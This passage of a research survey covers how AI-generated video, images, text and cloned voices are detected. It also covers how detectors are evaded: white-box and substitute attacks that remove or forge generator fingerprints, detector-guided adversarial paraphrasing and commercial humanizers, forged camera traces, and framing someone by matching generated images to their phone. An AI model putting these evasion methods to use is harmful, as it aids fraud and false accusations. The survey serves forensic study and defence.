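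The detectors had also learned to recognise where a video came from. Those trained on talking-face fakes and genuine videos from Celeb-DF++, an extended version of Celeb-DF, flagged 99.1% of the genuine videos in FaceForensics++ as fake. Such a detector could raise false alarms on nearly all genuine footage from an unfamiliar source.

These results do not settle what FakeCatcher itself measures, because Harraq and Aldwairi tested classifiers of similar design that do not compare different parts of the face. They had genuine test videos of only nine people, and without sensor readings they cannot say whether any of the fakes contained a pulse. All their fakes started from an existing photograph or video, so the results may not apply to video that a model generates entirely from a written description.

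### Blood flow across the face

Seibold and colleagues propose checking how the pulse spreads across the face instead of whether there is one. Blood does not reach every part of the face at the same moment or in the same amount, and a face swap might reproduce the average change of colour without these local differences. They made maps of local rPPG signals from some of their videos and trained a neural network to tell maps of genuine videos from maps of fakes. The network reached an AUROC of 87.4%, a result they describe as preliminary.

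That is well above chance but too low for screening large numbers of videos. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, as in the worked example at the start of this report, the detector would catch only about a quarter of fakes at a false positive rate of 1%. Seibold and colleagues do not report whether the same people appeared in training and testing, which can greatly affect the score. One weak detector in Harraq and Aldwairi's study scored 0.929 when its training data included genuine test videos, and 0.634 when neither the videos nor the people had appeared in training.

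FakeCatcher had already compared parts of the face, using 32 patches. It is still unclear whether the new maps capture blood flow or, once again, flicker. Running the same detector on the background and on shuffled frames would help answer that. More than a year after the Berlin study, Yang and colleagues still listed consistency across facial regions as future work.

A detector that measured local blood flow would be harder to fool by accident, but someone could still imitate the pattern on purpose. Seibold and colleagues expect attackers to try, and point to existing software, made to protect privacy, that edits the pulse in a video. Ciftci and colleagues had proposed a generator that would learn to produce convincing biological signals by training against their own findings. To build it, they would need a version of the pulse measurement that let the generator calculate how each change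 to the picture affects the result.

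## Traces that identify an image generator

Generative models unintentionally leave regularities in still pictures, known as generator fingerprints, much as face-animation software left the flicker that gave away its output. Investigators hope to use these fingerprints to identify the program that made a picture, for example to trace an abusive image to a particular company's product. The method comes from camera forensics, where examiners link a photo to a camera by the noise in the image.

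### From camera noise to generator fingerprints

Tiny manufacturing flaws make some pixels of a camera's sensor slightly more sensitive to light than others. The flaws leave the same faint pattern in every photo from that camera. To extract the pattern, an examiner runs a photo through a filter that removes noise and subtracts the result from the original. The remainder, called the noise residual, contains the sensor's pattern and remnants of the scene. Averaging the residuals of many photos cancels the remnants.

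Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2018), in *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?*, applied this procedure to generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN learns to make pictures by trying to deceive a second network that tells its output from real photos. The researchers assumed that the residual Rᵢ of each generated picture has two parts:

Rᵢ = F + Wᵢ

F is a fingerprint shared by all the generator's pictures, and Wᵢ is random noise that averages out. Averaging the residuals of 512 pictures produced a regular, almost repeating texture that differed from one GAN to another. To attribute a new picture, the method finds the fingerprint closest to the picture's residual. On 20 sets of GAN images and two sets of photos from Nikon cameras, it identified the right source 90.3% of the time. Mild JPEG compression of the GAN images lowered this only to 90.1%. Most mistakes involved two sets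 from the same generator.

Much of the texture comes from upsampling, in which a generator enlarges a small array of numbers in stages. The StyleGAN model described in *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020) turns 100 numbers into a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. One way to double an array is to insert zeros between neighbouring values and smooth over the gaps with a filter. Unless the filter smooths perfectly, a faint grid remains.

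The grid is easier to see in a frequency spectrum, which shows how much coarse and fine pattern a picture contains. Because the grid repeats at a fixed spacing, it produces bright spots at fixed positions. *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images* (2019) shows these spots a quarter and three-quarters of the way across the spectrum of a generated face, where two successive enlargements would produce them.

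But upsampling can't be the whole explanation. According to *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models* (2021), a generator's filters can learn to compensate for the grid if its training penalises errors in the spectrum. Durall and colleagues used the same errors to detect generated pictures and then proposed such a penalty, according to *Image Generation Models* (2026). A developer who wants better pictures can therefore weaken the fingerprint without meaning to help anyone evade detection.

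Many newer generators are diffusion models that work on a compressed version of the picture and use a separate network, the decoder, to turn the result into pixels. Different models can share a decoder, so *DNA* (2026) identifies the decoder's family first and then the model. It identified the correct model 83.25% of the time among 24 models in six families, using only five sample pictures from each model.

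### From measured features to a named source

Most attribution methods have two steps, which Yao and Juarez write as

F(x) = h(φ(x))

Here F is the whole detector. The extractor φ reduces the picture x to a set of features, and the classifier h names the candidate generator whose pictures usually have such features. The 14 methods tested differ mainly in the extractor. Nataraj19 counts how often each pair of pixel values occurs side by side. Durall20 summarises the frequency spectrum in 179 numbers, and Dzanic20 uses only three. Wang20 learns its own features, so its earlier layers act as the extractor and its last layer as the classifier.

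Yao and Juarez trained all the methods on pictures from 12 generators: six GANs, three diffusion models and three variational autoencoders, which are networks that learn to compress and rebuild pictures. The methods' accuracy at identifying the generator ranged from 24% to 98%, compared with 8% for guessing. The three least accurate methods came from research on telling generated pictures from real ones, which is a different task.

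### Five attack strategies

In this study, a white-box attacker knows the detector's extractor and classifier but has no inside access to any generator. The University of Edinburgh's March 2026 announcement of the study wrongly describes full knowledge as knowledge of the image generator.

White-box attackers can calculate their changes directly if the extractor's output varies smoothly with the pixels. Some extractors count pixel values or take other steps whose results change abruptly, so attackers can't calculate the changes directly. They then replace the extractor with a smooth formula that behaves similarly or, if there is no such formula, with a neural network trained to imitate the extractor.

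One black-box strategy uses a substitute classifier, which the attacker can train on pictures from the candidate generators without knowing anything about the detector. The other requires no knowledge and is a single ordinary edit: faint noise, slight blurring, light JPEG compression, or shrinking the picture by a tenth and enlarging it again.

The calculated attacks could change each pixel value by at most 0.025 of the full range, or about 6 levels out of 255. Yao and Juarez ran each attack on correctly attributed pictures with six step sizes, which set how far the pixels move in each round of the calculation, and counted a success if any step size worked. This somewhat overstates the success rates for the substitute attack, because an attacker without access to the detector, unlike a white-box attacker, cannot check which version works before releasing it.

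### Escaping one source and imitating another

The table shows results for seven of the 14 methods, in percent. The column for simple edits gives the most successful of the four.

| Method | Accuracy | Removal, white-box | Removal, substitute | Removal, simple edit | Forgery, white-box | Forgery, substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang20 | 98 | 100 | 78 | 49 | 100 | 6 |
| Giudice21 | 95 | 100 | 93 | 81 | 99 | 14 |
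| Nataraj19 | 91 | 98 | 85 | 51 | 52 | 11 |
| Song24-Freq | 84 | 31 | 71 | 69 | 3 | 7 |
| Dzanic20 | 79 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 26 | 26 |
| Marra19a | 67 | 100 | 10 | 14 | 98 | 0.5 |
| Song24-RGB | 64 | 91 | 2 | 1 | 16 | 0 |

Attackers with full knowledge of the detector (white-box access) removed the traces more than 80% of the time against 11 of the 14 methods. At least one simple edit succeeded more than half the time against six methods. The white-box attack did poorly against Song24-Freq only because it relied on a network that imitated the method's extractor badly. A white-box attacker could use the substitute classifier instead and succeed 71% of the time.

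With full knowledge of the detector, forgery succeeded from 3% of the time to almost always, depending on the method. Without access to the detector, it succeeded at most 25.5% of the time, and some of these successes were probably due to chance. Yao and Juarez picked each target at random from the 11 wrong generators, so an attack that changed the detector's answer without aiming at any particular generator would still hit the target about one time in 11. For Wang20, which had a removal rate of 78%, chance would give a forgery rate of about 7%, and the measured rate was 6%. The 25.5% rate against Dzanic20 is well above chance.

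The difference between the two goals has a geometric explanation. A detector divides the space of possible pictures into regions, one for each generator. Let dₜ(x) be the size of the smallest change that moves picture x into the region of generator t, and let y be its true source. Then the smallest sufficient changes are:

removal: the minimum of dₜ(x) over all t ≠ y

forgery of t: dₜ(x)

Removing the trace of a picture's true source never takes a larger change than forging the trace of a chosen one. Removal only has to move the picture across the nearest border of its source's region, while forgery has to move it into one particular region, which may be small or far away. If a detector only separates generated pictures from photos, removing the trace of generation means passing as a photo, because there is no other class. Yao and Juarez expect that adding generators to the list makes forgery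 harder but has little effect on removal.

They also compared the generators with one another, averaging over methods and attacks. Generators whose traces were hard to remove tended to have traces that were easy to forge, and vice versa. A company whose pictures are easy to trace may therefore also be easy to blame for pictures it didn't make. The traces of diffusion models and variational autoencoders were generally harder to remove and easier to forge than those of GANs. This would make sense if their regions were larger, since a picture must change more to leave a large region and less to enter one. The pattern depends heavily on the method, though. The diffusion model ADM was especially easy to forge under two methods that count pairs of pixel values, but not under the others.

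### Accuracy and robustness

The more accurate methods were generally easier to fool. The substitute attack removed the fingerprint from at most 35% of pictures against the five methods with accuracies below 70%, and from at least 56% against the other nine. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, the difference was much smaller, because almost every method failed.

Marra19a and Song24-RGB were the most resistant to attackers without that knowledge. Marra19a uses noise residuals, much like the 2018 method. Yao and Juarez think the structure of these residuals is hard to erase without knowing how the detector uses them. Song24-RGB measures how far a picture's colours depart from those of real photos. Yao and Juarez suggest that each generator's pictures form a tight cluster by this measure, which small changes to pixels rarely disrupt. But both methods misattribute about a third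 of unaltered pictures, too many for most investigations.

Yao and Juarez (2025) found in *SPRINT* that a detector can be both accurate and robust if part of it is kept secret. For each generator, a secret key selects 32 of the 196,608 colour values in a picture, and a neural network learns to predict them from the whole picture. The detector attributes the picture to the generator whose network makes the smallest error. An attacker without the key can build a similar detector, but it will predict different values, so changes that fool it seldom fool the real one.

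SPRINT identified the right source for 99.17% of pictures from the same 12 generators. No attack removed the fingerprint from more than 1.3% of pictures or forged it in more than 0.2%, although the calculated attacks could change pixels twice as much as before. This protection depends on keeping the key secret. An attacker who learned 16 of the 32 positions removed the fingerprint 16% of the time, and one who learned all 32 removed it 69% of the time and forged it 37% of the time. The tests did not include attackers who submit pictures to the detector and learn from its answers, as EvadeML did to beat the PDF detectors.

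Hiding part of an existing method worked much less well. Concealing 31 of Giudice21's 63 features from the attacker cut the success rate of white-box forgery from almost 100% to 15%, but accuracy dropped to 77% and simple edits still removed the fingerprint 93% of the time.

### Pictures outside the laboratory

A picture altered so that a detector names the wrong generator may still not pass as a photo. Yao and Juarez acknowledge that enough of the trace may survive to show that a machine made it. The university therefore overstated the evidence when it announced that removing the trace makes it difficult to tell whether a picture is AI-generated.

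Real attacks could have higher success rates than these, because Yao and Juarez used general-purpose calculations and an attack tailored to one method might do better. The rates could also be too high, since each covers a single method and a real attacker may not know which methods an investigator will use.

The simple edits matter most in practice, because people often compress and resize pictures, which could remove the fingerprint even when no one is trying to. According to *Proto-LeakNet* (2025), compression and smoothing easily destroy the fine detail that many methods rely on. Some newer methods may withstand these edits better. *Attribution as Retrieval* (2026) reports strong resistance to blurring and to JPEG compression at quality settings down to 85%, but ordinary edits are a much weaker test than changes designed to defeat the detector.

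A more basic limitation is that the detector always had to choose one of the 12 generators, all of them research models trained on the same collection of faces. Such a detector would misattribute any picture from a generator that was not on its list, even without an attack. *Face-trace* (2026) addresses this by rejecting faces that do not resemble any known generator's output and sorting them into groups that may each come from one unknown generator. *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026) notes that few researchers have studied unknown sources, and that most of them worked with GANs, which are generally easier to identify than current diffusion models or commercial systems.

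*Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) suggests that commercial services are hard to identify from the pictures they produce. It tested identification methods on pictures that six commercial services had made by reworking an existing image. Two standard methods that use only the finished picture identified the right service 22% and 37% of the time, where guessing would give 17%. A method that also compared the picture with the original reached 51%, but an investigator who finds a picture online will rarely have the original.

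Yao and Juarez suggest combining fingerprints with watermarks, which a developer can design to withstand attacks.

### Generated pictures that match a phone

Sensor noise, the older kind of fingerprint, has also become less reliable. In 2018, Marra and colleagues found no significant correlation between their GAN images and the sensor noise of two Nikon cameras. Klier and Baier repeated the comparison with newer generators and smartphones in *Boon or Bane* (2026).

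Klier and Baier compared 51 pictures from ChatGPT 5 and 99 from Adobe's Firefly Image 4 with the fingerprints of 22 smartphones. They followed the standard forensic procedure, which correlates a picture's noise residual with a camera's fingerprint and measures how far the highest peak in the correlation stands out from the rest. Examiners usually treat a value above 60 as a match. Every ChatGPT picture matched every phone, and the false positive rate for Firefly was 61%. An examiner who compared such a picture only with a suspect's phone would conclude that the phone had taken it.

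The false matches depended on an unexplained anomaly in the corner of the generated pictures. When Klier and Baier cropped all the images to the central 512 by 512 pixels, the false positive rate fell to zero for both generators. They write that cropping does not impair correct identification, but their evidence concerns the generators' fingerprints. They do not report whether cropped photos still match the phone that took them. This omission matters because the crop keeps only about 2% of a 12-megapixel photo and the sensor's pattern is faint.

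Klier and Baier also found that darker areas were noisier in both generated pictures and photos, with an average correlation of about −0.5 between noise and brightness in each. Earlier researchers had assumed that a sensor's noise depends on the light but that a generator adds the same noise everywhere. Klier and Baier suggest that the generators may have learned to make darker areas noisier from photos.

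*Deep Fakes* (2026), a presentation at the machine-learning conference ICML, points out that phones now use neural networks to merge and enhance readings from several sensors at several moments. This software can leave patterns of its own. Klier and Baier cite a 2021 study that found false matches between phones of the same model or brand, especially in photos with an artificially blurred background.

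Attackers can also copy camera traces on purpose. In *SpoC*, Cozzolino, Thies and colleagues (2019) trained a network to add the traces of a chosen camera model to GAN images while removing the GAN's own. The network needed sample photos from that camera model but no knowledge of the detectors and no queries to them. The resulting images fooled both camera-model identifiers and GAN-image detectors. SpoC imitates the traces of built-in processing that all cameras of a model share, not the sensor noise of a particular device. The smartphone results suggest that a forger might not need to imitate that noise under the standard procedure.

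Klier and Baier warn that someone could generate child abuse imagery to incriminate another person, and that the standard test could wrongly confirm the accused's phone as the source. Their data set is small, the phones are several years old and they tested only two generators, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere, but a value above 60 is no longer enough to tie a picture to a phone. An examiner can guard against this error by repeating the test on the centre of the picture and by comparing the picture with phones unconnected to the case, since a real photo comes from only one phone.

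Comparing the picture with the fingerprints of known generators can also help. In the uncropped tests, generated pictures typically scored above 60,000 against their own generator's fingerprint, about a thousand times the usual threshold. But the fingerprint worked only for pictures generated at the same resolution. At other resolutions, pictures typically scored around 30, no higher than phone photos, so a low score does not rule out a generator.

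## Machine-written text that reads as human

Language models, like image generators, leave unintended regularities in their output, and detectors look for these when a text has no watermark. But a text offers far less to measure than a picture. A student's essay may have only a few hundred words, while even a small picture contains many thousands of colour values. The imitator also has more freedom with text, because replacing every word can leave the meaning intact.

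### Predictability and trained classifiers

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word and usually picks one of the likelier ones. Its text therefore tends to be predictable to itself and to similar models, while people choose unlikely words more often. The simplest detector averages the log-probability of the n words in a text x:

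L(x) = (1/n) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that a language model gives to each word, given the words before it. The detector flags texts with a high L. The model that scores a text doesn't have to be the one that wrote it. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), for example, uses Llama-3-8B, which anyone can download. Many researchers instead use perplexity, which is e to the power of −L. If the model gave every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20.

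Predictability also depends on the subject, so newer methods compare the text's predictability with a baseline. DetectGPT makes many slightly altered versions of the text and measures how far the log-probability falls, because the drop is usually larger for machine-written text. Binoculars divides the text's perplexity by a measure of how improbable one model's predictions are under another, so that an unusual topic does not make machine-written text look human.

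Other detectors are neural networks that learn from labelled samples of human and machine text. OpenAI trained one, based on a language model called RoBERTa, to recognise text from its early model GPT-2. The commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram also work this way. Pangram's developers pair human texts with closely matching machine-written ones, which makes it harder for the network to rely on differences in subject. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranked Pangram first and GPTZero second among seven detectors.

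### A limit for every detector

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved a limit that applies to both kinds of detector and depends on the total variation distance between human and machine text.

At any threshold, a detector flags a certain set of texts. TV is the largest difference between the true and false positive rates that any such set can produce. It equals half the sum of the differences in probability for individual texts:

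TV = ½ · Σ |A(x) − H(x)|

A(x) and H(x) are again the machine's and the person's probabilities of producing x. It follows that at every threshold

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

AUROC is the area under the plot of these two rates. The highest curve that the inequality allows starts at a height of TV, climbs in a straight line to 1 at a false positive rate of 1 − TV, and then stays at 1. The area under the sloping part is its width, 1 − TV, times its average height, (1 + TV)/2, which makes (1 − TV²)/2. The flat part adds an area of TV. Together they give

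AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

No detector can have an AUROC above 0.875 if TV is 0.5, above 0.68 if TV is 0.2, or above 0.595 if TV is 0.1. The first inequality is even more restrictive for an operator who can tolerate few false alarms. At a false positive rate of 1%, a detector can catch at most 51% of machine-written texts if TV is 0.5, 21% if it is 0.2, and 11% if it is 0.1.

The best possible detector may fall short of the limit. The two bell curves used earlier to illustrate thresholds have a TV of 0.68, which limits the AUROC to 0.95, but the best possible detector achieves 0.92.

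The theorem holds for any two sources of text. Sadasivan and colleagues used it to predict that detection will become harder, which also assumes that the TV between machine and human writing shrinks as language models improve. They could not measure TV for real prose because there are far too many possible texts, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of these groups in web pages and in the output of four sizes of GPT-2. The estimated TV fell as the models grew. This is limited support for the assumption, since GPT-2 was trained only to continue web text, while today's assistants have had much further training.

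### More text from the same source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that small differences add up over several samples. Suppose a stylistic habit appears in 55% of a program's posts and 45% of a person's. A detector that measures only this habit has a TV of 0.1 and an AUROC of 0.55 on a single post. In 100 posts, the program would show the habit about 55 times and the person about 45 times, each with a standard deviation of about 5. The counts are then about two standard deviations apart, like the earlier bell curves, so AUROC rises to about 0.92. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector would catch over a third of such programs from 100 posts and about 95% from 400.

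Chakraborty and colleagues proved that as long as the two sources are not identical, the total variation distance (TV) between collections of texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow. The number of texts needed to tell the sources apart grows roughly as 1/TV², where TV is measured between single texts, so halving that distance quadruples the number. In one of their tests, giving a simple classifier two texts instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. If the scores followed bell curves, a second independent text would raise it only to about 0.81, so something other than the extra text probably contributed.

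The two results are compatible because Sadasivan and colleagues' limit applies to whatever the detector receives, and the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine writing is larger for a collection of texts than for a single text. The reply assumes that one source wrote the whole collection and, in its simplest form, that the texts are independent. If the texts are related, the detector needs more of them.

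These assumptions suit a social-media account that may be run by a program, but they suit a student's essay less well. A longer essay contains more evidence, but its sentences depend on one another, and the student may have written some paragraphs and generated the rest. A teacher could collect several essays by the same student, but this would not show which of them a machine wrote. Both results also describe the ideal detector, and a real one can miss differences that exist.

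### Why chatbots sound like chatbots

Whether better models write more like people depends on how their developers train them. A base model has learned only to continue text, nearly all of it written by people. Developers then use instruction tuning to turn it into an assistant that answers requests. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after this step by having them continue the first sentences of 256 human-written passages. GPTZero rated the continuations from the base version of Llama-3-8B 96.7% likely to be human on average, and Pangram rated them 98.8%. For the instruction-tuned version, the figures were 30.3% and 17.1%. These averages do not directly show what share of texts each detector would flag at a given false positive rate.

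The detectors seem to respond largely to habits that models acquire during instruction tuning. A company can improve an assistant in ways that users value and still move its prose further from human writing, contrary to the assumption that the total variation between human and machine text shrinks as models improve. But these habits can be removed. When Xu and colleagues trained the tuned models further on ordinary educational web pages, the models' text regained much of its human-likeness in the detectors' scores.

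### Rewriting towards human style

The usual way to disguise machine-written text is to have another program paraphrase it. In 2023, this worked well against detectors that measure how predictable the text is. When Sadasivan and colleagues paraphrased 1,000 GPT-2 passages of about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), the AUROC of DetectGPT, one such detector, fell from 0.965 to 0.598. OpenAI's trained detector did better. At a false positive rate of 1%, it still caught about 92% of the paraphrases, or 80% when the attacker could try ten versions of each passage and keep the one with the best score.

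Paraphrasing without guidance can make text easier to detect, because the paraphraser adds its own regularities. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) had a small model lightly rewrite ChatGPT answers to sound less formal, and no detector's AUROC fell. A second, heavier rewrite moved the scores towards the threshold but not clearly into the human range.

In *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025) used a detector to guide the rewriting. A language model proposes several likely next words, OpenAI's trained detector scores the text with each of them, and the program keeps the word that makes the text look most human. At a false positive rate of 1%, this cut detection by 99% on Fast-DetectGPT, a quicker version of DetectGPT, and by 64% on RADAR, which had been trained against a paraphraser. Plain paraphrasing had raised detection on both detectors. The average cut across eight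 detectors, two of which look for watermarks, was 88%.

The attack needs no access to the detector it targets, much like the substitute attacks on image attribution. Cheng and colleagues think it transfers so well because good detectors all learn roughly the same patterns in human writing. They did not test it on commercial detectors.

Xu and colleagues tested their method on GPTZero and Pangram. They asked GPT-5-nano to paraphrase 11,757 human passages and trained a model to turn the paraphrases back into the originals. They then used the model to rewrite 256 machine-written passages ten times in succession, without consulting any detector. Over the rounds, both detectors' scores moved towards human, but the text kept less of its original meaning. The method failed with GPT-4.1-nano, which they could train only through OpenAI's service. They suspect that the service keeps the model too close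 to its instruction-tuned behaviour.

In one of their examples, the original passage concerns a police force that apologised for a sandcastle and mentions criticism of London's police in 2016. Both detectors gave it a 0% probability of being human-written. After ten rounds, both gave it 100%, but the date of the criticism had changed to November 2018. The automatic grader still rated the preservation of meaning at 9 out of 10.

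### Commercial humanizers

People who want to evade detection can buy a rewriting service called a humanizer. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested one, Undetectable AI, on academic abstracts of 25 to 500 words. They had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each abstract in three ways, then put the results through the humanizer. The table shows how much GPTZero and Pangram 3.2 flagged for the 306 papers from 2013 to 2015, before capable language models existed.

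| Text | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 0% |
| Rewritten from the abstract alone | 64% | 38% |
| Rewritten with the article as context | 80% | 45% |
| New abstract written from the article | 97% | 84% |
| All three AI versions after the humanizer | 1.5% | 4% |

The first row gives the false positive rate. No false alarms in 306 texts is a good result, though a true rate of up to about 1% could produce it by chance. On these abstracts, the detectors rarely flagged human writing and were good at catching fully generated text, but they were almost useless once the humanizer had rewritten it. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the humanized abstracts still reported the science correctly.

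Humanizers performed less uniformly on a monthly public leaderboard. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) analysed its October 2026 results, for which 11 commercial humanizers rewrote 33 machine-written texts and seven commercial detectors scored them. The average probability the detectors gave of a text being human ranged from 0.13 to 0.96, depending on the humanizer. The lowest-scoring tool, listed as "undetectable-ai", is probably the same product that defeated both detectors in Karr and colleagues' test. Different versions, settings or detectors could explain the contrast, so a single result for a humanizer is weak evidence of how it will perform elsewhere.

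Wang and colleagues mainly examined whether the rewritten texts were still accurate. Their program compared numbers, names and quoted phrases before and after rewriting. Depending on the humanizer, 35% to 65% of the texts that contained any of these had at least one changed or dropped. Most changes were to quoted phrases, many of them only sample wording. For numbers and names alone, the range was 11% to 58%. Two AI systems checked the program's work, but no person did. The humanizers that evaded detection best did not reliably make more of these changes.

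In a separate test, Wang and colleagues compared five non-commercial or general-purpose detectors on 92 passages of US federal agency prose, each 80 to 300 words long. AI models, including GPT-4o-mini and GPT-6-Luna, rewrote each passage in a deliberately stereotypical AI style, and a freely available humanizer then rewrote the result. At a false positive rate of 5%, Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT, RADAR and OpenAI's old detector caught 4% to 8% of the AI versions and 5% to 20% of the humanized ones. The researchers set this threshold on the test passages, so the rates could be worse in use.

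The two detectors based on predictability did worse than guessing on the AI versions by 2026 models, with AUROCs of 0.37 and 0.39. They tended to rate the human originals as more machine-like than the AI text. This may be partly because the AI had rewritten human passages instead of writing from scratch. *ARB* (2026) provides matched texts of both kinds. According to Wang and colleagues' account of its results, these two detectors caught 91% to 94% of directly generated text at a false positive rate of 1%, but only 15% to 31% of human text that a language model had rewritten.

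The fifth detector was Jev, a general-purpose model that returns a probability for each possible answer to a question. When asked who had produced the text, it caught 73% of the AI versions and 57% of the humanized ones at the same false positive rate of 5%. Even the humanized passages therefore differed from human writing in ways the other detectors missed. At an ordinary threshold of 0.5, however, Jev also labelled 24% of the human originals as AI.

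### Human writing flagged as machine-made

The best commercial detectors now rarely mistake human writing from before ChatGPT for machine-written text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran GPTZero and Pangram on 200 human texts from RAID, a public test collection, and neither flagged any. Both also caught every text that the researchers generated with three recent models.

In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran a larger test on writing for which an accusation of AI use matters. They used GPTZero to check essays of 250 to 500 words from 7,462 applications to a US master's programme. It flagged almost none of the essays from the three admissions cycles before applicants could have used ChatGPT. By 2025, it flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants, even though the programme prohibited AI use.

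Isley and colleagues also found no evidence that false positives were more common among international applicants or those who had taken an English test. Earlier research, including a 2023 paper by Liang and colleagues, had concluded that detectors were biased against non-native English writers. The new result covers one detector and one programme, whose applicants may write better English than many students. It suggests that the bias is not inherent in detection, but does not rule it out in other detectors or for weaker writers.

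People who use AI to improve their own text now face a clearer risk of being flagged. In Karr and colleagues' test, Pangram flagged 64% of the older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones after Gemini had reworked only their wording, and GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The prompt asked for more than corrected grammar, so lighter edits might trigger fewer flags. The flags were correct in that a machine had changed these texts, but they could not show whether the ideas were the author's or whether the rules allowed such help. Students who write in a second language may have the most reason to seek this help. HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (2026), an opinion piece about UK universities, argues that detection systems already treat international students as the group most likely to cheat.

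Among unaltered abstracts published from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 27% in theology and 2% in chemistry. Nobody knows how many of their authors had used AI, so the flags are not necessarily errors. Across originals and rewrites together, texts with more long and academic words received higher scores, which could make writers in some disciplines more likely to be flagged.

Detectors can also disagree about recent writing. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 articles, 500 that Pangram had labelled as AI-generated and 500 that it had labelled as human. GPTZero disagreed with 108 of the AI labels and 10 of the human labels. The researchers did not know who had written the articles, so they could not tell which detector was wrong.

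Someone can also cause a false accusation on purpose. Sadasivan and colleagues took a human passage that a detector already misjudged and placed it in front of other human texts, which made the detectors they tested less accurate. They also attacked a system that stores everything a language model writes and checks new texts for similarity to what it has stored. If a malicious teacher asked the model to paraphrase a student's essay, the system would store the paraphrase and then report the original as machine-written. The attack worked every time in their tests.

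### What a flag counts for

Many universities used an AI detector from Turnitin, a company that sells plagiarism-checking software, but some have stopped. In *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023), Vanderbilt University calculated that Turnitin's claimed false positive rate of 1% would have meant around 750 wrongly flagged papers in a year. According to the Higher Education Policy Institute, the University of Waterloo dropped the detector in September 2025, citing its unreliability and the risk of wrongful accusations, and Curtin University followed in January 2026.

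Washington State University (2026) cancelled the service in February. The university had run 148,547 assessments through Turnitin in the autumn of 2024 and estimated that a 1% error rate would have produced about 1,485 false flags. This estimate is slightly too high because only human-written work can be falsely flagged. Between 2023 and 2025, 33% of its hearings on alleged AI use ended with a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's result was the only evidence. The university did not regard a flag alone as proof, so these findings do not necessarily mean the students were innocent.

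The near-zero false positive rates reported above are for GPTZero and Pangram, so they do not show whether these universities were right about Turnitin. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* cites the base-rate problem, which remains even when the false positive rate is low. Because the university does not know how many students use AI, it cannot say how likely a given flag is to be correct.

Other universities keep the software but require more evidence. The University at Buffalo told Government Technology that instructors must have evidence besides the detector's result to show that a student used AI without authorisation. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories and the student's own explanation of the work. Such evidence records how someone wrote the text, and a humanizer cannot change that record by rewriting the final version.

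Readers still suspect AI writing when they have no detection software. The admissions office that Isley and colleagues studied used none, but its staff gave lower ratings to essays they believed were AI-written. Their AUROC at recognising AI-written essays was only 0.70, and GPTZero did not flag about a third of the essays they suspected. Washington State University Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) records complaints that the software was removed mid-semester. Only some courses could replace written assignments with in-person assessments.

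## Cloned voices and speaker verification

A cloned voice has to pass as one particular person, whereas a disguised essay only has to seem written by a human. Criminals have a reason to clone voices because some banks and public bodies let callers identify themselves by voice. HSBC UK (2020) claimed that its VoiceID system had stopped £208 million of attempted fraud in less than ten months. Ulster Bank offers a similar service in place of a password, and its *Voice ID* page tells customers that their voice is unique. However, anyone can record a voice, and software can now copy it.

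### Comparing two recordings

Speaker verification starts with enrolment, when the customer provides a sample of speech. A neural network called a speaker encoder turns the sample into a list of numbers, the embedding. When someone later calls and claims to be that customer, the encoder does the same with the new recording. The system then compares the two embeddings, a and b, often by the cosine of the angle between them:

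s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The score is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The system accepts the caller if the score is above a threshold. Wang and colleagues, who organised the ASVspoof 5 competition, built a verifier of this kind. Its equal error rate (EER) was about 5% when it had to tell the claimed speaker from other people, but much higher when impostors used cloned voices.

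An encoder learns to give similar embeddings to different recordings of the same person, whatever the person says. If it learns only from human speech, nothing in its training teaches it to tell whether a person or a program produced the sound. Cloning software copies largely the same vocal features that the encoder measures, and Wang and colleagues explain that some programs work from a single embedding of the victim's voice.

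### Combining two scores

Designers therefore add a second detector, called a countermeasure, which judges whether speech is genuine regardless of who is speaking. A stranger using their own voice should pass the countermeasure but fail the comparison with the enrolled recording. A good clone passes the comparison, so the countermeasure has to catch it.

Simply adding the two scores can let an excellent voice match outweigh strong evidence of a fake. Probability theory gives a better rule. Let V be how many times more probable the recording is if the customer made it than if another person did. Let G be the same ratio for the customer and a cloning program. If a share ρ of impostors use clones, the ratio for the customer against all impostors is R, where

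1/R = (1 − ρ)/V + ρ/G

If half of all impostors use clones, V is 1,000 and G is 0.01, then R is about 0.02, so the recording is 50 times more probable if an impostor made it than if the customer did. Adding the logarithms of V and G is the same as multiplying the ratios, which gives 10 and wrongly favours the customer. The smaller ratio dominates in the correct rule, so the result is close to taking the lower of the two scores.

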